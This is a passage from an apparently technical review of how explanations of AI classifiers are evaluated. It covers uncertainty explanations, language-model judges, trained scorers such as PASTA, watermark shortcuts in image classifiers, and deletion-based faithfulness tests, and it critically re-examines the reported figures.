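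A model that is nearly always confident could score well just by always sounding sure. The paper therefore recommends comparing answers at similar levels of confidence before averaging. *MetaFaith* (2025) does this with ten confidence bins.

F also doesn't account for the effect of length. Ten moderately hedged sentences get the same score as one, although the readers Steyvers and colleagues studied would probably find the ten more convincing.

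### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Readers who see "I am not sure" know to be careful but not what to check. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes CLUE, a method that is meant to identify the source of the model's uncertainty. Sun, Warren and colleagues first described it in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). The model reads a claim and two passages of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE then works in three stages.

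1. It computes the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the three answer probabilities, −Σ P log P. Entropy is 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three are equal.
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, to find pairs of phrases that the model linked. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
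3. The original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty. In a second version, called steering, the researchers also reduce its attention to all other words while it writes.

The baseline was the same model with a prompt that asked it to find the relevant agreements and conflicts by itself.

Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the texts and checking whether the explanations mentioned the insertions that changed the entropy most. The correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03 for the baseline, between 0.01 and 0.09 for CLUE, and between 0.02 and 0.10 with steering. CLUE did better than the baseline, but even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The choice of model may matter more than the method, because a model trained for reasoning reached 0.12 with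 the baseline prompt alone.

Twelve people then ranked the three explanations for 40 claims on five criteria: helpfulness (helping to check the claim), coverage (including everything important), non-redundancy (avoiding repetition and irrelevant material), consistency (not contradicting the input), and overall quality.

| Criterion | CLUE ranked first, both versions together | Baseline ranked first | Mean rank, baseline | Mean rank, CLUE | Mean rank, CLUE with steering |
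|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 28% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 72% | 28% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Non-redundancy | 76% | 25% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | 72% | 29% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | 68% | 33% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

The ratings are weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations. The paper emphasises that people ranked CLUE first about twice as often as the baseline, but random rankings would give the same result because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The mean ranks are a fairer comparison, and they differ by at most 0.22. The raters also disagreed with one another. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 comparisons.

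An example from *Show me the evidence*, which used CLUE's explanations, suggests why readers may struggle with them. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. One passage denied that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" that energy. The explanation cited this denial as conflicting with the claim, but also cited the words "never generate" from the same sentence as agreeing with it. This misrepresents the evidence, though it could still describe the model faithfully if those words did lower the model's certainty.

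In that study's experiment, the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice. They followed 32% of the wrong advice when they saw CLUE's explanations and 36% when they saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Some participants found CLUE's explanations contradictory. All participants could also read the evidence, so the explanations may have added little.

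## Can another model do the scoring?

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive. Steyvers and colleagues needed 301 participants to test explanations from three language models, and testing a fourth would require new participants. A program could grade the explanations instead.

One option is a judge model, a language model that grades explanations against a written rubric. It needs no extra training, because the rubric is part of its prompt. Another is a trained scorer, a network that learns from explanations people have already rated and predicts the ratings of new ones. (The phrase-critic was also a trained scorer, but it learned from altered sentences.)

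A program given the image, the explanation and the predicted class can check whether the evidence is visible and whether it fits the class. It also needs the output confidence to run the confidence check. It cannot determine which evidence the classifier used.

### Grading five kinds of explanation

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a judge model grade four multimodal models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model received one or five labelled photographs for each of two, three or four classes, then classified a new photograph. The photographs came from four collections, covering everyday objects, textures, flower species and pet breeds. The models answered in five formats:

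- the class label alone
- a label with a short written explanation
- a label with a list of visible features
- a label with if-then rules for every class and a note of which rule the photograph satisfies
- a label with axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes that software can check

The paper reports 2,080 runs and 4,608 explanations. The number of explanations implies 5,760 classifications in all, so each run seems to have included one new photograph per class.

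The judge was OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini. It received the new photograph, the possible classes, the model's full answer, a description of the requested format and the rubric. The labelled examples were left out to reduce computing costs. The judge was told to grade how well the explanation supported the predicted class, regardless of whether the prediction was right.

The judge scored explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. "Hallucination free" measures whether everything cited is visible, and "textual groundedness" measures whether the explanation mentions everything relevant in the image. "Local discriminativeness" measures what share of the cited features distinguish the predicted class from the other candidates, from 1 for none to 5 for all. The other six criteria are correct counting, readability, conciseness, specificity, following the format and logical coherence.

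Of the nine scores, local discriminativeness is the closest to a class check, but the judge is given the predicted class, whereas people in a guessing test are not. None of the scores concerns confidence, so an explanation that sounded certain about a prediction made with 0.55 confidence would lose no marks.

| Format | Accuracy | Cites only visible things | Mentions everything relevant | Distinguishes the class | Logical coherence |
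|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 93.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Written explanation | 93.6% | 4.46 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| Feature list | 93.1% | 4.81 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| If-then rules | 92.3% | 4.77 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Axioms | 90.1% | 4.40 | 2.31 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that having to explain a prediction makes it less accurate, but most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% with labels alone to 83.0% with axioms. The average for the other three models fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and LLaMA 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with axioms.

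Qwen's axioms scored 1.06 for mentioning everything relevant and 1.69 for distinguishing the class, but 4.16 for citing only visible things. The prompt's template used placeholders such as "F1" for the features. A model that copied them without filling them in would get scores like these, because its explanations would leave out everything relevant but also cite nothing that isn't visible.

Logical coherence scores fell sharply for all four models, but the rubric may be partly responsible. It measures whether the sentences build into a smooth deduction, while the prompt for axioms prohibited natural language in the final step. The paper suggests that dedicated logic software would check axioms better.

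### What the correlation with accuracy means

The score for distinguishing the class tended to be higher when the prediction was right, with a correlation of 0.21 for axioms and between 0.30 and 0.35 for the other formats. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a model that finds distinguishing evidence can both predict correctly and put that evidence into words.

The correlation may have other causes. The four models rank in the same order on this score as on accuracy, so some of the correlation may come from differences between models. The judge can also recognise what the photograph shows. If a model calls a beagle a pug, the judge will struggle to find pug features in the picture, even though it is instructed to ignore whether the prediction is right.

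The correlation also doesn't show which features the model used. A model could classify a flower by its leaves and still get a perfect score for an explanation that cites its petals.

The score fell from 3.86 with two possible classes to 3.40 with four. The paper takes this as a sign that distinguishing evidence is harder to find when there are more classes. But part of the fall comes from how the score is defined, since a feature that separates a beagle from a pug may not separate it from two other breeds.

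### Does the judge agree with people?

To validate the judge, three researchers graded 192 of the 4,608 explanations with the same rubrics, with two of them grading each explanation. The sample contained three explanations for every combination of model, collection and format, including at least one for a wrong prediction where possible. The table compares the judge's scores with the average of the two human scores.

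| Score | Rank correlation | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything relevant | 0.741 | 0.672 |
| Readability | 0.732 | 0.276 |
| Follows the format | 0.729 | 0.555 |
| Distinguishes the class | 0.656 | 0.865 |
| Logical coherence | 0.624 | 0.560 |
| Specificity | 0.607 | 0.646 |
| Conciseness | 0.498 | 0.198 |
| Cites only visible things | 0.376 | 0.474 |
| Correct counting | 0.234 | 0.867 |

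The correlation exceeds 0.60 for six of the nine scores, the same six on which axioms did clearly worse than every other format. Axioms made up a quarter of the sample, so the judge and the researchers may have agreed largely because both gave axioms low scores. Correlations within each format would show whether the judge can also rank explanations of the same kind.

The correlation for the evidence check, 0.376, is one of the lowest. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute this to how little the scores varied, since nearly all were close to 5, and not to an unreliable judge. That may explain the low figure, but it also means the test could not show whether the judge catches invented evidence. The judge's scores averaged about 4.6. If the human scores did too, giving every explanation a 5 would have produced an average error of 0.4 points, lower than the judge's 0.474.

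The paper also reports an agreement score that gives 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a difference of one point and 0 for anything larger. The score for distinguishing the class was 0.64, so the judge and the human rater must have differed by two or more points in at least about 15% of cases. The researchers did not report how well they agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how much better a judge could do.

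A second judge model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, graded many of the same explanations. The correlation between its scores and the first judge's was 0.54 for distinguishing the class, 0.34 for citing only visible things and 0.17 for counting. Results on the last two criteria could therefore change a lot with a different judge.

Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not just answering at random. A judge validated against three researchers may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary readers think.

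Judges may also do worse in specialised fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compared several judge models with a legal expert on rationales for classifying the outcomes of human rights cases. Most kappas were between 0.2 and 0.4, which is only fair agreement, and these figures were unreliable because there were just 30 documents. The judges often disagreed about the same document.

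### Training a scorer on human ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer called PASTA to predict how people would rate an explanation. They took 1,000 images from four collections: indoor scenes, everyday objects and animals, monuments, and cats, dogs and cars. They applied 20 explanation methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and six that produce lists of concepts. They ran many of the methods on several classifiers, which gave 46 combinations of method and classifier.

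Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, rated the explanations after completing training that the team had developed with a psychologist. Five of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, producing 633,000 ratings of about 21,100 explanations. Each person would have had to rate roughly 4,400 explanations, although the paper says 147.

The scorer works in three steps.

1. A pretrained network that handles both images and text converts the explanation into a list of numbers. Heatmaps go in as an overlay on the photograph, and concept lists go in as text with the 15 most important concepts.
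2. The system adds the predicted class to this list.
3. A small network predicts the rating. Only this network learns from the human ratings, and its target is the most common of the five ratings.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_similarity + β · L_squared error + γ · L_ranking

The ranking loss penalises pairs of explanations that the scorer puts in the wrong order. For explanations 1 and 2, with human ratings m and predicted ratings m̂, it is

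max(0, −(m̂₁ − m̂₂)(m₁ − m₂))

For example, if people rate one explanation 4 and another 2, but the scorer predicts 3.0 and 3.5, the loss is 0.5 × 2, or 1.0. If the scorer gets the order right, the loss is zero.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the scorer on images and combinations of method and classifier that were not in its training data. The table gives results for the version based on SigLIP, one of four pretrained networks they tried, as the rank correlation between its scores and the most common human rating. The last column gives the same correlation for a randomly chosen rater.

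| Question | Scorer | Human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a large change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

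The scorer does moderately well on the first two questions and poorly on the rest. The human figures are somewhat too high because the rater's own vote helps determine the most common rating. The scorer's figures may also be too high, because the team split the data by combination. The scorer could therefore train on Grad-CAM heatmaps from one classifier and be tested on those from another.

The preprint also reports that PASTA and an earlier model of human expectations rank three methods consistently, but its numbers don't fully support this. The earlier model scores RISE well above Grad-CAM, while PASTA gives Grad-CAM 3.15 and RISE 3.11. Both score the third method far below the other two.

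### How people rated the 20 methods

The human ratings are informative even without the scorer. The table gives average answers to the first question for six of the heatmap methods on three classifiers. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, ViT-B is a Vision Transformer, and CLIP matches images with descriptions of the classes.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
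| Deep Feature Factorization | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenGradCAM | 3.09 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

The classifier mattered about as much as the method. FullGrad on ResNet50 had the highest rating of all 46 combinations, but on ViT-B it had one of the lower ratings.

The paper says people tended to prefer LIME and SHAP, based on how often these methods appeared among a rater's 12 favourites. But LIME had the lowest average rating of any method on ResNet50. The paper also says people preferred heatmaps to concept lists, but on the first question both have a simple average of about 2.8 over the 46 combinations.

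### Does a judge reward what is typical of the class?

The main objection to automatic judges is that they may reward evidence typical of a class over evidence the classifier used. For Colin and colleagues' husky-or-wolf network, an accurate explanation would cite the snowy background, but a judge that relies on general facts about wolves would probably mark it down. An explanation that cited the animal's long muzzle would score well even if the network had not used it.

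The rubric for distinguishing the class is prone to this problem. The judge had to estimate what share of the features are "pathognomonic", a medical term for signs that occur in only one disease. It never received the labelled examples, so it had to rely on its prior knowledge of the classes.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues reply that this knowledge was good enough. They had the second judge grade the explanations with and without the labelled examples. The average score for distinguishing the class barely changed, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.627. Many explanations could still have changed rank at that correlation, although they call the ranking robust. Grading the same explanations twice under identical conditions would have shown how much of the change was noise.

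The reply also addresses a different problem, because the labelled examples show the judge what the classes look like but not which features the model relied on. The prompts told the models to use only visible evidence and no outside knowledge, but this doesn't guarantee that they did. The paper acknowledges that it cannot distinguish between what the models learned from the examples and what they remembered from training.

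PASTA is open to the same objection, because its first question to raters is whether the explanation matches their own. Fifteen of the raters also described in their own words what identified the class, and they gave slightly higher ratings to concept lists that resembled their descriptions. The explanation is the scorer's only information about how the classifier works. Removing the predicted class from the scorer's input lowered its correlation with human ratings only from 0.501 to 0.497, perhaps because the photograph usually shows the class anyway.

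Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the human ratings with a faithfulness measure based on altering parts of the image. For the first question, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.08, depending on how they altered the image. They argue that human ratings and faithfulness scores capture complementary qualities, and they recommend using PASTA together with a faithfulness measure.

They also tested what happens when an explanation method aims for a high PASTA score. RISE hides random parts of an image and looks for the masks that give the predicted class the best score. They replaced that score with a weighted average:

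λ · PASTA score + (1 − λ) · class score

With λ at 0, this is ordinary RISE, and with λ at 1, only the predicted human rating counts. For a photograph classified as "home or hotel", raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the PASTA score from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the measured faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The paper describes the result as beginning to "hallucinate zones of interest while omitting others". For a photograph of a Renaissance building, faithfulness hardly changed (0.069 and 0.067). The first photograph shows that a scorer can give a higher score to an explanation that fits the classifier less well, though two photographs are too few to show how common this is.

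Choosing among finished explanations seems less risky. Using PASTA to pick the best-rated method for each image gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods.

### Using a judge only to label concepts

A judge model could also have a narrower job. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests directly which concepts a classifier depends on. The method represents each concept, such as "forest", as a direction in the network's internal numbers, then erases concepts and checks whether the prediction changes. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

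Keeping only the concept "forest" was enough to preserve the prediction for some correctly classified photographs of deer, and keeping only "harbour" was enough for some photographs of ships. One of the paper's research questions is how far classifiers rely on relevant concepts rather than irrelevant ones like these.

To check whether the classifier relies on sensible concepts, someone has to label each concept as relevant or irrelevant to each class. With 300 concepts and ten classes, this takes 3,000 labels, which would be tedious for people but quick for a judge model. The erasure test would determine which concepts the classifier depends on, and the judge would only decide whether that dependence makes sense. If the judge labelled "forest" irrelevant to deer, the concept would stay in the explanation and show that the classifier was using a shortcut. A person could review the labels and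 correct mistakes.

This approach depends on how well the erasure works. On car images that one network classified correctly, the same search found an average of 548 sufficient sets of concepts per image with one erasure method and 92 with another. With so many sufficient sets, finding that "forest" was enough for the network to classify an image as a deer does not rule out that "antlers" would have been enough too.

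## Can an explanation pass all three checks and misdescribe the classifier?

It can. In a hypothetical training collection, one photographer took most of the western grebe photographs and put a watermark in the corner of each. A neural network trained on it learns to recognise the watermark and ignores the bird. The test photographs come from the same collection, so the network is usually right. Its confidence is high when the watermark is clear and lower when it is faint.

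A separate text generator explains the classifier's predictions. It receives the photograph, the predicted species and the output confidence, but nothing from inside the network. Training rewarded it for mentioning features that are visible in the photograph and typical of the species, in wording that suits the confidence. At a confidence of 0.97, it writes, "This is clearly a western grebe, with a red eye, a white neck and a black back." At 0.60, it writes, "This may be a western grebe," and cites the same features.

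Both explanations pass all three checks. The features are visible, together they identify the species, and "clearly" and "may be" match the two confidence levels. A judge model that favours typical features would also score both explanations highly. However, the network used none of these features. Covering the watermark would change its prediction, but covering the bird would not.

### Watermarks in real collections

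*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a very similar case with photographs of horses. It compares two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a corner that nobody had noticed. A Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, relied mainly on the tag, while a deep neural network relied on the horse and rider. Both were very accurate on the test photographs.

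When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Neural networks learn such shortcuts too. The network in the same study recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding researchers had added to make the images square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes, and changing the padding method strongly affected the output. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, a widely used network, uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

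A generator trained on captions would probably have explained both horse classifiers' predictions by mentioning a mane, hooves and a rider. That explanation would have been roughly right for the neural network and wrong for the Fisher vector model.

### Why better scoring does not help

Any score computed only from the input, the explanation, the class and the confidence can be written as

S(x, e, c, p)

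where x is the input, e the explanation, c the predicted class and p the output confidence. If two classifiers give the same c and p for x, the score of e is the same for both. When e describes how one of them decides and the other decides differently, e is true of the first and false of the second, but S cannot show this. A better object detector, more readers or a stronger judge model would change S, but it would still be the same for both classifiers. Averaging over a collection doesn't help either if the classifiers agree on every item in it.

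Schuff, Adel and colleagues make the same point about plausibility in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022). They imagine an explanation that is plausible and faithful for one system, then replace the system but keep the explanation. The explanation is still just as plausible, but it is no longer faithful if the new system decides differently.

Two classifiers that give identical outputs on one collection of photographs can still differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to use them. The watermark network and a network that looks at plumage agree only on the photographs in the collection, and would disagree about a grebe photographed by someone else. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, a test that used only the collection would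 wrongly treat these two networks as reasoning alike.

In such cases, changing the inputs is enough to tell the classifiers apart. If two classifiers gave the same output for every possible input, we could tell them apart only by examining their internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms.

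The argument also applies to Confidence Indication. The attributions it uses can come from inside the classifier, but it uses only their totals, as the shuffling example showed.

A more promising test compares the parts of the input that influence the explainer with those that influence the classifier. The grebe generator would fail because its sentences depend on the bird, while the network's predictions depend on the corner. Passing would not prove faithfulness, because, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, two processes can give similar weight to the same inputs and do completely different things with them. The paper nevertheless conjectures that an explainer whose attributions closely matched the classifier's for every answer would have to be modelling it faithfully.

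### Agreement with people and deletion tests

The grebe example shows that an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ, but not how often they do. Atanasova and colleagues measured both in the study that introduced Confidence Indication.

The measure of agreement with people was average precision, which compares a ranking of each text's words by attribution with the words that human annotators had marked. At each marked word in the ranking, one calculates the share of words up to and including it that are marked, then averages these shares. If the annotators marked two words and these rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

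The paper measures faithfulness by masking from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and recording the classifier's performance at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. The paper's formula uses the loss in performance, which would make higher areas better, but its results treat lower areas as better, so the reported figures are presumably areas under the curve of performance, not loss.

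The table shows results for the Transformer on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related. The last column gives the confidence errors after up-sampling.

| Attribution method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Agreement, untrained network | Deletion area (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.254 | 37.05 | 0.258 |
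| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.255 | 38.01 | 0.259 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.292 | 55.24 | 0.224 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.292 | 56.05 | 0.158 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.264 | 48.14 | 0.136 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 0.356 | 0.280 | 56.98 | 0.242 |
| Random | 0.297 | – | 56.05 | 0.276 |

The confidence check and the deletion test rank the methods differently. Shapley sampling had the second-lowest confidence error but did no better than random in the deletion test. Its deletion figure may be a copying error, because it matches the random one down to the standard deviation. But the pattern is the same on the tweets, where Shapley sampling had the lowest confidence error on the Transformer but a deletion area of 52.99, compared with 56.45 for random attributions and 37.04 for gradient × input with the L2 norm.

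On e-SNLI, agreement with people and the deletion test mostly favoured the same methods. Atanasova and colleagues say that a high score on one does not necessarily go with a high score on the other, but they are comparing networks, not methods. The convolutional network had the best (lowest) deletion area, 31.55, although its highest agreement score was 0.600, below the Transformer's 0.624. Much of its advantage in deletion area comes from its weaker performance, since a curve that starts lower has less area under it. Dividing each area by the network's performance on the full texts gives 41.5 for the Transformer and 41.1 for the convolutional network.

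The two scores disagree more clearly on the film reviews. With gradient × input and the L2 norm, the Transformer's agreement score was 0.193, more than twice the 0.079 for random attributions and the highest of any method. But its deletion area was 50.22, slightly worse than the random figure of 49.26. The random figure may again come from the convolutional network, but the same method scored 49.20 there, so it did little or no better than random on either model. People would have found the highlighted words fairly reasonable, but masking them did about as much damage as masking random words.

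The untrained networks serve as a control. On e-SNLI, the Transformer's agreement score fell from 0.624 to 0.254 without training, so the agreement depended on what the network had learned. The LSTM's gradients, however, scored 0.502 with training and 0.410 without, and on the film reviews they scored 0.108 and 0.106. An untrained network has learned nothing about film reviews, so these scores cannot reflect good reasons. Perhaps a word's position affects its gradient even in an untrained network, and people tend to mark words in the same positions.

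The agreement score also uses attributions for the correct label rather than the predicted one. When the network is wrong, the score applies to an explanation of a decision the network did not make. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness because these labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

The two tests would give opposite results for the grebes. A faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark, which no annotator would mark, so its agreement score would be very low. But it would score well on the deletion test, because covering the watermark changes the prediction.

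### When human rationales fail the tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, took the opposite approach and tested the words that people had marked as if they were a classifier's explanation. They used two scores:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

Here p is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts from the full text. A rationale should score high on both, meaning that the marked words alone should preserve the prediction and removing them should weaken it.

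Carton and colleagues tested six datasets, covering personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, film reviews, reading comprehension, fact-checking and e-SNLI. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four classifiers, the average comprehensiveness of human rationales ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, so the classifier often kept much of its confidence without any of the words that people considered important. In five of the six datasets, the same rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers.

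Low scores had several causes. In some cases the annotators had left something out:

- A rationale for a claim about an album's release date omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005.
- In a comment with two personal attacks, the annotator had marked only one, so the rationale's comprehensiveness was 0.001.

In other cases, the classifier had not learned something the annotators assumed. One text said that a man "sits on a couch", and the claim was that he was lying down. The rationale had a comprehensiveness of 0.999, so the classifier needed the marked words, but its sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric because the words are enough for a person, but the low score describes this classifier correctly.

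The scores can also be misleading. The annotators marked nothing in the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." because it contains no attack. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much a rationale improves on an empty text:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

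Suppose the probability of "no attack" is 0.98 for the full comment and 0.95 for an empty one. An empty rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.97 but a normalised sufficiency of 0. A rationale that gave a probability of 0.97 would have a sufficiency of 0.99 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. Normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness divided by the fall in probability when the whole text is removed. After these corrections, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

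A text cut down to its rationale also looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's output may change for that reason alone. On MultiRC, the reading comprehension collection, the human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet the classifier was more accurate with the rationales alone than with the full texts. A rationale can therefore lower the classifier's confidence in its original answer while helping it answer correctly.

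Neither human marks nor deletion tests are a reliable gold standard. But deletion tests run the classifier again on a changed input, which provides information that the three checks lack. They could distinguish the watermark network from one that relies on plumage.

### Training explanations to score well

Researchers can also train a system to maximise a score that is useful for judging explanations. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) did this with a BERT network that labels a text and selects sentences from it as the explanation. The network scores each sentence between 0 and 1 for its importance to the predicted class.

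To train for Confidence Indication, they took the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the sentence scores. A linear layer converts these four numbers into an estimate p̂ of the output confidence p, and training adds the error to the network's other losses:

L_CI = |p − p̂|

The table shows the effect on new texts. The gap is the average difference between the output confidence and the score of the highest-scoring sentence. Agreement is the F1 score between the selected sentences and the sentences people marked.

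| Collection | Gap without the objective | Gap with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Agreement without | Agreement with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 89.4% | 87.9% | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 0.05 | 0.04 | 71.4% | 71.1% | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.12 | 0.05 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 73.8 | 74.3 |

The gap shrank in all three collections, but the selected sentences became barely more similar to those people chose, and accuracy improved only on the film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues call the comparison of gaps a control experiment because they expected training for a property to improve it.

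Training can close the gap by changing the sentence scores, the output confidence or both. In one example, the network selected a sentence praising a film's "astonishing special effects" both with and without the extra training objective. Its confidence was 0.99 each time, but it labelled the review negative without the objective and positive with it. The positive label was correct. A score that compares only the sentence's importance with the confidence could not have shown which label the sentence supported.

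Better evidence that the training had some effect on how the network decided comes from removing part of the input rather than from the confidence score. Given only the question and answer from MultiRC, without the document, the network had an F1 score of 49.7 when trained with the confidence objective and 59.4 when trained without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the objective made the network rely more on the document.

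Even deletion scores become less informative when used as training targets. Another of the study's objectives rewarded explanations that preserved the prediction when the network received only the selected sentences. On FEVER, this raised the share of preserved predictions from 85.1% to 97.4%. But the network also kept its prediction 83.6% of the time when it received only the unselected sentences, so the selected sentences were usually unnecessary. One reason is that the claim alone was often enough to predict the answer. The network trained without the extra objectives was 75.7% accurate when it received only the claims.

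A score is weaker evidence if the system was trained on it, because the system also learns to produce unfaithful explanations that pass. Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and that 95% of the faithful ones pass a check but only 50% of the unfaithful ones do. An explanation that passes then has a 66% chance of being faithful. If training raises the pass rate of unfaithful explanations to 90%, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for an explanation that hasn't been checked.

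Competition between researchers can have a similar effect without anyone training on the score directly. Schuff and colleagues studied ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard, which scores explanations by comparing the sentences a system gives as support with those that people chose. The scores correlated poorly with human ratings of the explanations, and they became less informative the more they were used. The ratings reflect how good an explanation seems, so the scores were a poor guide even to plausibility.

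### What a failed check can reveal

The grebe example shows that passing the checks proves little about how a classifier decides. A failed check can still reveal a real error in the explanation, regardless of which features the network used. For example, the explanation may cite a feature that is not in the photograph.

Failures on the class check are most useful when the explanation comes from the classifier itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the source tag because the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted a corner of the picture that nobody would recognise as a horse. A fluent caption about manes and hooves would have hidden the problem. The researchers also grouped the heatmaps for all the horse photographs automatically and found four patterns: a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The odd heatmaps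 led them to test the tag, and removing it confirmed that the model relied on it.

A trained generator can make a classifier harder to check because its explanations can pass checks that cruder ones would fail. This is a good reason to build written explanations from the classifier's own components.

### Turning neurons into sentences

*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that does this for convolutional networks. The system works with an existing classifier and does not change the classifier's predictions.

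1. Layer-wise relevance propagation picks the ten neurons that contributed most to the prediction.
2. A program called MILAN finds training images that strongly activate each neuron and describes what they have in common, such as "water".
3. The system divides the image into a three-by-three grid and notes where each neuron was active.
4. GPT-4 turns this list of descriptions and positions into a short text.

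According to one explanation, the network classified a picture as "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom. The grebe generator never received this kind of information.

Wojciechowski and colleagues compared their system with the image captioning method Show, Attend and Tell, and with NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and explains its answers. Annotators read each explanation and covered the parts of the image it cited, up to half the image's area. In a second test, they covered everything except the cited parts. In a third, they used a list of MILAN's neuron descriptions to choose up to five neurons that matched the explanation, and the researchers disabled those neurons. The table shows how often the classifier's prediction changed.

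| System | Cited parts covered (higher is better) | Everything else covered (lower is better) | Matching neurons disabled (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Neuron-based system | 88% | 66% | 66% |

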